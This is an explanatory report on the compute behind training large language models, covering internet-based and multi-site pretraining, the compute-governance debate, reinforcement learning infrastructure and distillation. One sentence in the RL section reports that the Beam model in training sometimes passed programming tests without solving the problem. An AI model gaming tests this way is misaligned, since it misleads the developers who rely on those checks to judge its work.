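Epoch AI puts a price on the loss. Going from one group to eight had the same effect on quality as dividing the training computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, then:

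**computing needed, relative to a single cluster ≈ 1.5^(log₈ M)**

For 10,000 groups, log₈ *M* is about 4.4 and the factor is 6. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation, and it extends far beyond any experiment.

Google's results with eight groups look better than a factor of 1.5 would predict, but the benchmarks are too coarse to rule that factor out. Under ordinary training, ten times as much text raised the 2-billion-parameter model's text score by 6.7 points, so 1.5 times as much would raise it by little more than one point. Scores vary by about that much for no obvious reason. With eight groups, for example, the model scored a point higher with simulated hardware failures than without them.

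Compressing the updates raises the model's error further. In Google's tests with simulated failures, rounding to 4 bits raised the error by 0.09%, while rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Other methods work with 2 bits because each group records what it left out and adds it to its next update.

### Models trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used such a method for what it describes as the largest pretraining run over the internet up to March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP.

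Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval, and a blockchain-based system paid for useful work. In each round, a group trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits. A validator checked whether a sample of the updates reduced the model's error, and penalised groups whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text. Up to 20 groups contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point.

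Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters trained over the internet, an exchange took 8.3 minutes and the chips were computing 82% of the time.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues give. The compression settings imply an update of about 2 GB, and each group had to download updates from up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. The limit may have applied to each chip rather than to each group, in which case the groups had much faster connections than an ordinary household. They also had much better hardware, since each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, a more powerful data-centre chip than the H100.

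Covenant-72B scored much higher than earlier internet-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It got 67.1%, while INTELLECT-1 got 32.7%. Consilience got 24.2%, about the score expected from guessing among the four answers. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text in a conventional cluster, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since they learned from different data.

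Covenant-72B is still about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4 in training computing:

| Model | Training | FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6×10^22 | 8,000 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9×10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8×10^23 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cluster | 3.3×10^24 | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Cluster | 3.8×10^25 | 13 |
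| Grok 4 | Cluster | 5×10^26 | 1 |

The figures for Consilience and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same formula. Epoch AI's range for internet runs before Covenant-72B goes up to 6×10^23 FLOP, so which run holds the record may depend on how one counts compute. Covenant-72B used about one order of magnitude less compute than DeepSeek-V3, two less than Llama 3.1 405B and three less than Grok 4.

### How far internet training can grow

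The gap could close if recent growth continued. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of four every year, and Epoch expects internet training to catch up in about five and a half years. The latest runs suggest a slower pace. Computing rose eightfold between the technical reports on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Both growth estimates are weakly supported, since the recent one rests on only two runs and the longer trend began with very small projects.

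The available networks are also small. Epoch estimated the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9×10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest data centres of late 2025. That estimate is probably too high. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 80 days. That would put the real speed at around 7×10^16 FLOP per second, about 4,000 times less than those data centres.

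Epoch estimated a ceiling by looking at the largest past projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating such figures directly as AI training capacity, because the two kinds of work use chips very differently. Bitcoin gives a higher estimate. Its network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on a gigawatt of AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin attracts that equipment by paying its participants. The network behind Covenant-72B also pays participants, but it attracted far less equipment by value for that run.

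Epoch concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that it is unlikely to be done with a frontier amount of computing this decade. The companies that own enough chips have little reason to train this way, since their own data centres are more efficient.

### Pooling Europe's chips

Governments might also want to link data centres that are too small on their own. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (July 2026), examines this option for Europe. It finds that linking sites would make power easier to secure, because countries could process grid connections for several smaller sites in parallel. It also finds that political agreement would be easier, because more member states would host part of the infrastructure.

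Pooling sites does not reduce Europe's shortage of chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate European capacity at the beginning of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. By 2030 they expect about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States. The American figure for 2026 looks low, because Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The true gap may therefore be wider.

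Pooling could still matter a great deal. At 40% utilisation, 123,000 H100s could complete about 1.1×10^27 FLOP in 8.6 months, twice the size of Grok 4's run. This assumes that every AI chip in Europe works on one model, that the distance between sites causes no loss, and that no chips are needed for experiments or serving users. Even a third of the chips could complete a run of more than 3×10^26 FLOP. If the RAND report is right that each cluster in Europe is too small for frontier work, none of them could complete a run of that size alone.

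### The dispute over oversight

Authorities that want to supervise large training runs usually start with large clusters, because they can see the clusters and contact their owners. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training weakens this approach. If a developer splits a run among several cloud companies, none of them sees all of it. A network without a central coordinator also has no operator whom a government could order to stop the run.

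As of 2025, no training network had become fully decentralised, and the one that later trained Covenant-72B doesn't appear to have been either. Participants could come and go, but a government would still have had someone to contact, because the developers chose the data and changed the learning rate during the run, and the updates passed through a commercial storage service.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, consider the fears about decentralized training overstated. In Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing. The article adds that a secret network of data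 centres would need so much fibre that building it would attract attention.

The argument about ownership is stronger than the one about fibre. Laying cables with a capacity of 6 petabits per second would be conspicuous, but Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which required no new network between the sites. If low-communication training works as well for frontier models, unusual construction will no longer reveal a dispersed run, though the number of chips will matter as much as before.

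Kryś and colleagues agree that this holds at the frontier. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent, and they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. They are more worried about capable models some way behind the frontier, to which the ownership argument applies less. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's strictest duties for AI models begin. Training runs over the internet will reach that level in early 2028 if they grow fivefold a year, or in spring 2027 if they grow 20-fold a year. In either case, they could still be far smaller than the largest runs at that time.

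*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that dispersed training is feasible at rising cost, but it extrapolates far beyond the scale at which anyone has tested such training. It recommends registries that record who holds AI chips, and limits on both the memory and the computing power of unregistered hardware.

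Registries suit the problem because spreading a run over several sites doesn't reduce the computing it needs. A run of Grok 4's size takes about 56,000 H100s for 8.6 months in a single cluster. Split among eight groups, it would take about 84,000 to get the same result in the same time, using Epoch's factor of 1.5. A rule that applies only to large sites could miss all eight groups, but one that counts chips by owner or restricts their sale would affect the dispersed run more than the concentrated one, because its developer has to obtain 50% more chips. Transferring updates during reinforcement learning puts less strain on the connections between sites, and Transformer names a shift towards this kind of training as the development most likely to make oversight harder.

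## Fine-tuning, from prepared examples to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning begins with a finished file of weights, so the developer no longer needs the cluster that produced it. Supervised fine-tuning is in effect a short extra pretraining run on a small amount of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) also took very little computing for DeepSeek-V3, but by 2026 at least one developer had spent more chip time on it than on pretraining. Most RL chip time goes into running the model rather than training it, so fewer of the chips have to be synchronized.

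### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, except that the software counts only errors in the prepared answer, because the model should learn to answer requests rather than write them. The network still has to process the request, which takes computing power.

The pretraining formula of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token therefore works here too. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per example, that is 3 billion tokens, or a five-thousandth of the pretraining text. One pass over them would take about 7×10^20 FLOP. At the pretraining speed per chip, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in a quarter of an hour, and 256 chips in about two hours.

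Fine-tuning on prepared examples requires the same fast links between chips as pretraining. But it takes few steps, so a developer can use a much smaller cluster, as long as the model fits in the cluster's memory.

### One company's ledger

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), by Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues at the Indian company Gnani.AI, gives an unusually detailed account of chip time by stage. The company adapted Nemotron 3 Nano, an open Nvidia model, to eight Indian languages. The model has about 32 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. Most of the work was continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on large amounts of new text.

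| Stage | Nvidia H200-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model for new tokens | 139 | 0.3% |
| Continued pretraining, main phase | 25,147 | 47.2% |
| Continued pretraining, higher-quality text | 4,988 | 9.4% |
| Continued pretraining, long documents | 4,977 | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | 1.4% |
| Compression to an 8-bit format | 8 | under 0.1% |

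Supervised fine-tuning took almost a third of the total, far more than the DeepSeek example suggests. Gnani used about ten times as many examples as DeepSeek, some 15 million in the final collection, and trained in several rounds. In the last round, the model processed 80.5 billion token positions, including padding, but only about 15 billion were answer text that it learned from. Even so, all the supervised fine-tuning would have taken less than three days on the 256 H200s Gnani used.

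The share is also high because the table excludes Nvidia's pretraining of the starting model on some 25 trillion tokens. At the 10,826 tokens per second per chip that Gnani reached in its main phase, that pretraining would take about 640,000 H200-hours. Including it would reduce supervised fine-tuning's share to about 2.5% and RL's to 0.1%.

Raj and colleagues also exclude the computing used for tests, retries, discarded runs, experimental versions and translating examples. They discarded one round of fine-tuning because they had split the data incorrectly, and then rebuilt the collection. Another developer repeating the work would therefore need more than 53,000 chip-hours, unless everything went right the first time.

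The RL stage used 763 chip-hours. After 40 steps, the model's score on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems had risen from 51.0% to 85.8%. But Raj and colleagues attribute 94% of this gain to the model more often putting its final answer in the marked box that the grading software reads. When it did use the box, it was right about as often as before. The model also picked up a bad habit of answering in English during the same run. On one test in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because none of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. A short RL stage can thus change a model's behaviour a great deal without adding much to its abilities.

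### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL the model produces its own training text. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. Chips running copies of the current model, here called generators, attempt each task several times. Gnani used 16 attempts per task.
2. A program or a second model scores each attempt.
3. The software compares the attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage, a number that is positive if the attempt did better than the others and negative if it did worse.
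4. The training chips change the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The training chips send the new weights to the generators, and the next step begins.

Gnani calculated the advantage as follows:

**advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the other attempts) ÷ standard deviation of all rewards in the group**

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.8 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Gnani's software discarded such groups and generated others. In one experimental run, it discarded 35–49% of the groups whose answers a program had checked.

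RL therefore depends on a supply of tasks that can be scored reliably and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model in training. The American company Reflection AI reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it gathered several million tasks from public sources, commercial suppliers and its own software, and kept nearly a million. It also used a second model to review successful attempts at programming tasks, because the model in training sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

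### Why generators take most of the chips

Counted in FLOP, generating is the cheaper half of the work. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for generating a token, and another 2 if a fixed reference copy of the model also reads it. With *P* for the number of active parameters and the usual 6 for the update, this gives:

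**RL computing per token ≈ 2P (generate) + 2P (reference copy, optional) + 6P (update)**

Generating still takes more chip time because, as Epoch AI points out, memory speed limits it. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If it works on a single attempt, it has only about one operation to do per byte and spends nearly all its time waiting. Working on hundreds of attempts together helps, because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. But it also has to store intermediate results for the text of every attempt, which limits how many long attempts fit in its memory. The update doesn't have this problem, because the text already exists and the chip can process thousands of its tokens at once.

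The generators also have to produce the attempts that the software later discards and, when the model uses tools, process what the tools return. Reflection AI found that through much of Beam's RL run, the generators had more new input tokens to process than tokens to generate.

The split between generators and training chips varies from run to run. Beam used between 3.9 and 5.4 generator chips for every training chip. Epoch reports that the generators for INTELLECT-2, a model trained with RL over the internet, used four times as much compute as the training chips. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) shows that the best division of a fixed RL compute budget between attempts, updates and scoring depends on model size and the kind of scorer. A larger model needs more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts and updates.

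### Two kinds of infrastructure at one company

A developer can alternate the same chips between generating attempts and training the model, as Gnani did. This wastes a lot of time when some attempts take much longer than others. In Beam's RL run, the model worked on long programming and research tasks. Half of its attempts took less than about 12 minutes, but 2% took over an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. If the training chips had waited for every attempt in a batch before updating the weights, they would have been idle most of the time.

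Reflection AI therefore ran the two activities on separate chips and let each proceed without waiting for the other, an arrangement called asynchronous RL. The generators worked continuously. The training chips took whatever attempts were complete, updated the weights and sent them out. Each generator switched to the new weights in the middle of its current attempts, so a single attempt could contain text from several versions of the model. By the time the training chips used a token, the version that produced it was on average five updates old. This made the data less accurate. The probabilities that the generators and the training chips assigned to the same tokens differed about two and a half times as much as just after a restart, when both had the same weights. The difference was still small, and training remained stable.

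Reflection AI pretrained Beam and ran its RL on the same type of chip, Nvidia's GB300, so the two stages are easy to compare. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21.9 days | about 4 weeks |
| Chips in total | 6,144 | about 10,500 |
| Chips training the model together | 6,144 | up to 1,920 |
| Chips generating attempts | none | up to 8,576 |
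| Size of a full checkpoint | 7.7 TB | 14.5 TB |
| Steps between checkpoints | 250 | 2 |

The RL run used more chips than pretraining, but the group that had to work in step was less than a third as large, at 1,920 chips. These chips exchanged gradients as a pretraining cluster does. The generators needed fast links only within each copy of the model. Reflection AI kept the heaviest traffic inside racks of 72 chips, where the links are about 18 times as fast as those between racks.

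The tools needed no AI chips. The model ran programs in sandboxes, which are disposable, isolated computer environments. Reflection AI spread its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in four regions, rented from two cloud companies.

Separating generation from training also made the run less sensitive to interruptions. During pretraining, a failure stopped all 6,144 chips, and the cluster typically took about an hour to return to full speed. It recovered 103 times in 21.9 days. In the RL run, only about 16% of failures affected the training chips. When a generator failed, the others kept working while the software replaced it and restarted its attempts. One large fault took down several racks, and the run lost about 7% of the groups in a batch. Reflection AI also changed the number of training chips during the run without losing progress. A developer that temporarily loses some of its chips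 can therefore continue an RL run at reduced speed, as long as it keeps enough for the training group.

### Generators in other places

If generators can work with slightly old weights, they don't have to be near the training chips. Prime Intellect tested this with *INTELLECT-2* (2025), training an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, using generators spread across the internet. Epoch counts more than 800 contributing machines. The generators could be consumer graphics cards. Strangers operated the generators, so separate validators checked that each attempt came from the right model before the training chips used it. The training chips sent new weights to relay servers, which passed them on, so no single site had to upload hundreds of copies.

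The generators kept working while the new weights were on their way. How fast a connection they need follows from the size of the weights and the delay that the training method tolerates:

**bandwidth ≈ size of the weights ÷ (tolerated delay in steps × time per step)**

The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB in a 16-bit format, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download them in about 85 minutes. If each training step took 20 minutes, the generators would be about four steps behind. Epoch gives two to five steps as the usual lag in asynchronous RL.

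The weights of a model of Beam's size are about 1 TB and would take 22 hours to send over the same line, which is far too long. To receive them within five 20-minute steps, a site would need about 1.3 gigabits per second, and shorter steps would need proportionally more. One copy can serve all the generators at a site, so this is the requirement for the whole site. It is comparable to the 2 to 5 gigabits per second of the links over which Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model. The generators send back mostly text, which is much smaller than the weights.

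This supports the view that RL is easier to disperse than pretraining, though nobody has shown it with a frontier model. INTELLECT-2 had about a sixteenth as many parameters as Beam. Beam's generators were in data centres with fast networks, and only its sandboxes are known to have been far apart. Prime Intellect returned to a central site for its next, larger RL run. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes that run's software, which still keeps the training chips and the generators on separate machines. A small program on an ordinary processor sends attempts from the generators to the training chips and sends updated weights back. The company could in principle spread such a system out again, but its return to one site suggests that developers still prefer to work at a single site when they can get enough chips there.

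Even if all the generators are elsewhere, a developer still needs a group of well-connected chips for the updates. Beam's group would count as a large cluster by itself. Its 1,920 GB300s have about as much 16-bit computing power as 4,400 H100s, more than twice as much as the cluster on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Low-communication training might allow a developer to divide this group too, with the same loss of quality as in pretraining.

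### How RL computing has grown

In DeepSeek's models, RL quickly grew from a minor use of compute to a substantial one. DeepSeek reports in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that turning the V3 base model into a reasoning model took about 147,000 H800-hours. Of these, 101,000 went into R1-Zero, a first version trained with RL alone, 41,000 into R1 itself and 5,000 into making training examples. The total is about 29 times the compute used for all of V3's post-training, but only 5.5% of that used for V3's pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company states that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

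xAI went further, according to its own account. When it released Grok 4, it announced that it had carried out RL on the scale of pretraining, using its cluster of 200,000 chips. It did not give the figures in FLOP. If RL made up half of the 5×10^26 FLOP that Epoch estimates for Grok 4's training, it took more than six times as much computing as the entire pretraining of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

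| Model | Release | RL or all post-training, relative to pretraining | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% | chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100%, according to xAI | not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% | cost |
| Beam | October 2026 | up to about 220% | chip-hours |

Beam's figure of 7.1 million chip-hours is an upper bound. It assumes that 10,500 chips ran for four weeks, but Reflection AI may not have used all of them for the whole period. Pretraining took about 3.2 million chip-hours.

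The RL run probably took fewer FLOP than pretraining, although it used about twice the chip time. Beam's pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, almost exactly as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The RL estimate requires a guess at the utilisation of the training chips. Reflection AI measured an average of 18% during pretraining, and 7.7% when it trained Beam on very long texts afterwards. At these rates, 1,920 chips would do between 0.8 and 1.9×10^24 FLOP in four weeks. Generating the attempts adds about a third if none are wasted, which brings the RL run to between a third and three quarters of the FLOP of pretraining.

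How much computing RL can use productively is still an open question. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run on a model with 8 billion parameters. In that run, the model's success rate followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then flattening towards a ceiling. Larger models had a higher ceiling. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run predicted the results of the second 50,000 well. Developers can therefore use a partial run to forecast whether the rest is worth running, much as they use small models to make forecasts before pretraining.

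Reflection AI reports no sign of a plateau in Beam's run. On a test of difficult programming tasks, the model solved 35% when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. Its score on a web search test also rose from 50.1% to 57.9% before it had trained on any search tasks. A change in format could explain Gnani's result in mathematics, but it is hard to explain this gain that way alone. The two companies' findings on the ceiling are compatible, since a large model may not have come close to its ceiling yet.

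Two other papers estimate the best division of computing between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to the results of many small training runs and finds that the best share for RL rises from about 20% of total computing for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the division mathematically for a greatly simplified model. It finds that pretraining should always get the largest share, and that the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. A frontier developer could not set its budget from either result, because the first would need to hold for models hundreds of times larger and the second leaves out most of what makes real models complicated. But they are a reason not to assume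 that RL's share will keep rising.

### GPT-5 and the turn away from larger pretraining

OpenAI's choices in 2025 are further evidence that post-training can compete with pretraining for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling up post-training. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern. The article quotes Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

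A smaller pretrained model makes particular sense for a developer who plans to do a lot of RL. Each attempt takes less compute, so the same number of chips can produce more attempts and more updates. The smaller model also needs less compute to answer customers' questions.

Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments. Epoch also regarded the drop as temporary and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for its next flagship model, once the company had learned how to use more computing productively in post-training.

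### Reinforcement learning on a desktop machine

At the other extreme, *Nautile-370M* (Chenebaux, 2026) describes a model with 371 million parameters. Chenebaux pretrained it on about 600 billion tokens using a group of Google's TPU chips, then did the RL on a single DGX Spark, a desktop computer made by Nvidia. The RL and a round of fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers together raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 28.0% to 33.4%.

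The result shows that RL does not inherently require a cluster. The method is the same as Gnani's, with a small correction for models that fail most of the time. But the computing needed for each attempt grows with the size of the model and the length of the attempt, and frontier RL has increased both. Beam has 63 times as many active parameters as Nautile. Nautile can handle 1,024 tokens at a time, while Reflection AI allowed Beam up to 256,000 tokens of output in tests during the run. An attempt of the maximum length would take about 16,000 times as much computing for Beam as for Nautile, before counting the extra computing needed for attention over long texts. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts during post-training. Beam's weights alone would take up about 1 TB, far more than a desktop machine can hold.

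Nautile's gain was also small, and the model still gets two thirds of problems meant for schoolchildren wrong. An RL stage run on hardware that fits on one desk is weak evidence of how much computing it takes to train a large model to work for hours on a programming task.

### A light stage or a second large run

Fine-tuning can be a light stage, as with DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 0.2% of the computing, and Gnani, which used 763 chip-hours for RL, or a second large training run, as with Grok 4 and Beam. The difference depends mostly on what the developer wants from it. Teaching a model to follow instructions, use a certain format or prefer a certain style takes little computing, because the ability is already in the weights. Making it much better at long tasks takes more, because it has to make a great many long attempts.

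DeepSeek-R1 lies between the two, and it may matter most to a regulator. It was close to the best reasoning models of its time, yet anyone with the base model's weights could repeat all of its reported post-training on 512 H800s in about 12 days. An RL run like Beam's would take about 19 months on 512 GB300s, which are much faster chips. A rule that affects only holders of several thousand chips would not have affected R1's post-training at all, but it would make a run like Beam's so slow that the model might be out of date before it was finished.

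The gap between these cases is likely to change as methods improve. R1's figures come from the first year of RL on this scale, when relatively little RL brought large gains. If later gains need as much computing as Beam's did, access to chips will restrict frontier RL about as much as it restricts pretraining. Unlike in pretraining, though, a developer can draw most of those chips from several places, use older or weaker ones as generators, and lose some of them for a time without stopping the run.

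## Distillation

An RL run like Beam's takes thousands of chips for weeks, and most of them only generate attempts for the model to learn from. A developer can skip much of this work by distilling a teacher model that has already been through RL. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, partly to make up for a shortage of chips. Even with distillation, the student still needs pretraining, and somebody has to build the teacher.

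### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers many requests and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model in place of human writers. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so any model that answers the developer's requests can serve as a teacher, as R1 did for V3.

A developer can also train the student on the teacher's output probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60% and "therefore" 35%. A written answer contains only one of the two words, while the probabilities show the student that either would do. The training software changes the student's weights to reduce this quantity at each position in the text:

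**difference = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher ÷ p_student)**

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models agree exactly. *On-Policy Distillation*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that training on the teacher's written answers leads to the same result on average, because the teacher picks its words according to these probabilities. Learning from the probabilities directly usually takes less text.

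The teacher model's probabilities take up far more space than the tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per probability, each position needs 200 kilobytes, against about 4 bytes for the token. Developers therefore keep only some of the probabilities or calculate them during training. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a post about training software, describes a way to request only the probabilities needed for training.

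In both of these forms, the student usually trains on text that a better model wrote. When it later works alone and makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation that its training did not cover, and one mistake leads to others. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads each answer and gives every token a score:

**score = log p_teacher − log p_student**

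If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is about −4.1. If both gave it 90%, the score is zero. The training chips then update the student as in RL, with this score in place of the advantage.

RL gives one reward for a whole attempt, so a student that fails doesn't learn where it went wrong. In distillation, the teacher scores each word. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the difference with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the words that began this wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it.

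Scoring is fast because the teacher processes a finished text in one pass instead of generating a new one token by token. The method also needs no program or second model to check whether an answer is correct.

| Form | Who writes the text | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | The teacher | Text only |
| Output probabilities | Usually the teacher | Probabilities at every position, so normally the weights |
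| On-policy distillation | The student | The probability of each token the student wrote, so normally the weights |

On-policy distillation can in principle work through a remote service. Thinking Machines Lab queried the teacher through an API that returned only the probabilities of the student's tokens. But companies that sell access to closed models usually return text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens in the model's own answer, so a developer distilling from a competitor's closed model is mostly limited to written answers. A developer can use any of the three forms with its own model or one whose weights are public.

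### What distillation saves

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that a model with 32 billion parameters did better on reasoning tests when trained on R1's answers than when trained with a long RL run. Smaller models also did well. According to Thinking Machines Lab, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, after training on 800,000 examples from R1.

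Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model and published the chip time. The starting model had already trained on a teacher model's written answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | not reported |
| With RL added | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On 64 chips, the RL would take almost 12 days and the distillation 28 hours. This tenfold difference in chip time is a more reliable finding than the gap between the two scores, which equals only about two problems because AIME 2024 has just 30. The chip time for distillation does not include the earlier RL that made the teacher good at reasoning.

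Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this result. It first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 written answers, reaching a score of 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps and used 1.7×10^20 FLOP for teacher and student together. The company estimates that the student would have to train on about 2 million written answers in total to reach 70% without on-policy distillation. The extra training would take 1.5×10^21 FLOP, nine times as much as the distillation. If the developer also had to generate the extra answers, the total would be about thirty times as much as the distillation.

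Those ratios apply only to the last ten points. Both routes start by writing 400,000 answers and training on them, which takes about 1.2×10^21 FLOP. In total, the on-policy route takes about 1.4×10^21 FLOP and the other about 6.1×10^21, a little over four times as much. The 6.1×10^21 figure is a projection, because nobody trained this model on the 2 million answers.

The first step, training the student on written answers, is hard to skip because it can teach the student something new. On-policy distillation makes some of the student's existing behaviour more likely and some less likely, so if the student never writes a useful line of reasoning, the teacher has nothing to score highly.

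Developers can also combine a teacher with RL. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check whether each of the student's answers was right. For right answers, the teacher's probabilities decided which tokens got the most credit. Wrong answers got the normal RL penalty, because the teacher's weighting would have pushed the student furthest away from the tokens the teacher preferred. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 8 billion. The paper reports average scores over ten mathematics tests.

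| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 46.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.0 |
| RL | 57.4 |
| Distilled RL | 59.0 |
| Teacher | 59.0 |

In this experiment RL beat on-policy distillation, which is the opposite of what the Qwen team found. On-policy distillation improved the student quickly but soon levelled off, while RL kept improving it slowly.

Wang and colleagues find that distilled RL takes about as much computing as RL. Each update takes slightly more, because the 8-billion-parameter teacher replaces a reference copy of the student. After the first part of the run, each step took less time than with RL, because the student had learned from the teacher to give shorter answers.

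Their comparison leaves out the computing used to train the teacher, which they had first trained with RL on the same collection of about 17,000 problems. The teacher, a model twice the student's size, was trained for about 130 steps, compared with 160 steps of RL for the student. If the two models' answers were similar in length, training the teacher took more than one and a half times as much computing as running RL on the student. For a gain of 1.6 points over RL, distillation makes sense only if the teacher already exists or can serve many students.

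A teacher model that scores well doesn't always produce a better student. Wang and colleagues trained a second teacher to give shorter answers. It scored almost exactly as well as the first, but its student averaged 56.9, compared with 59.0 for the first teacher's student, perhaps because a small model needs steps that the second teacher had learned to leave out. On-policy distillation did worse than RL when the student and teacher came from different model families, scoring 35.3 against 36.9.

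LMSYS ran on-policy distillation on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The student had 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active, and the teacher was a version of the same model that reasoned more briefly. The student learned to shorten its reasoning without losing performance. This shows that a developer can change a model's behavior on one server, but the student did not have to learn anything difficult.

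### Reinforcement learning in separate pieces

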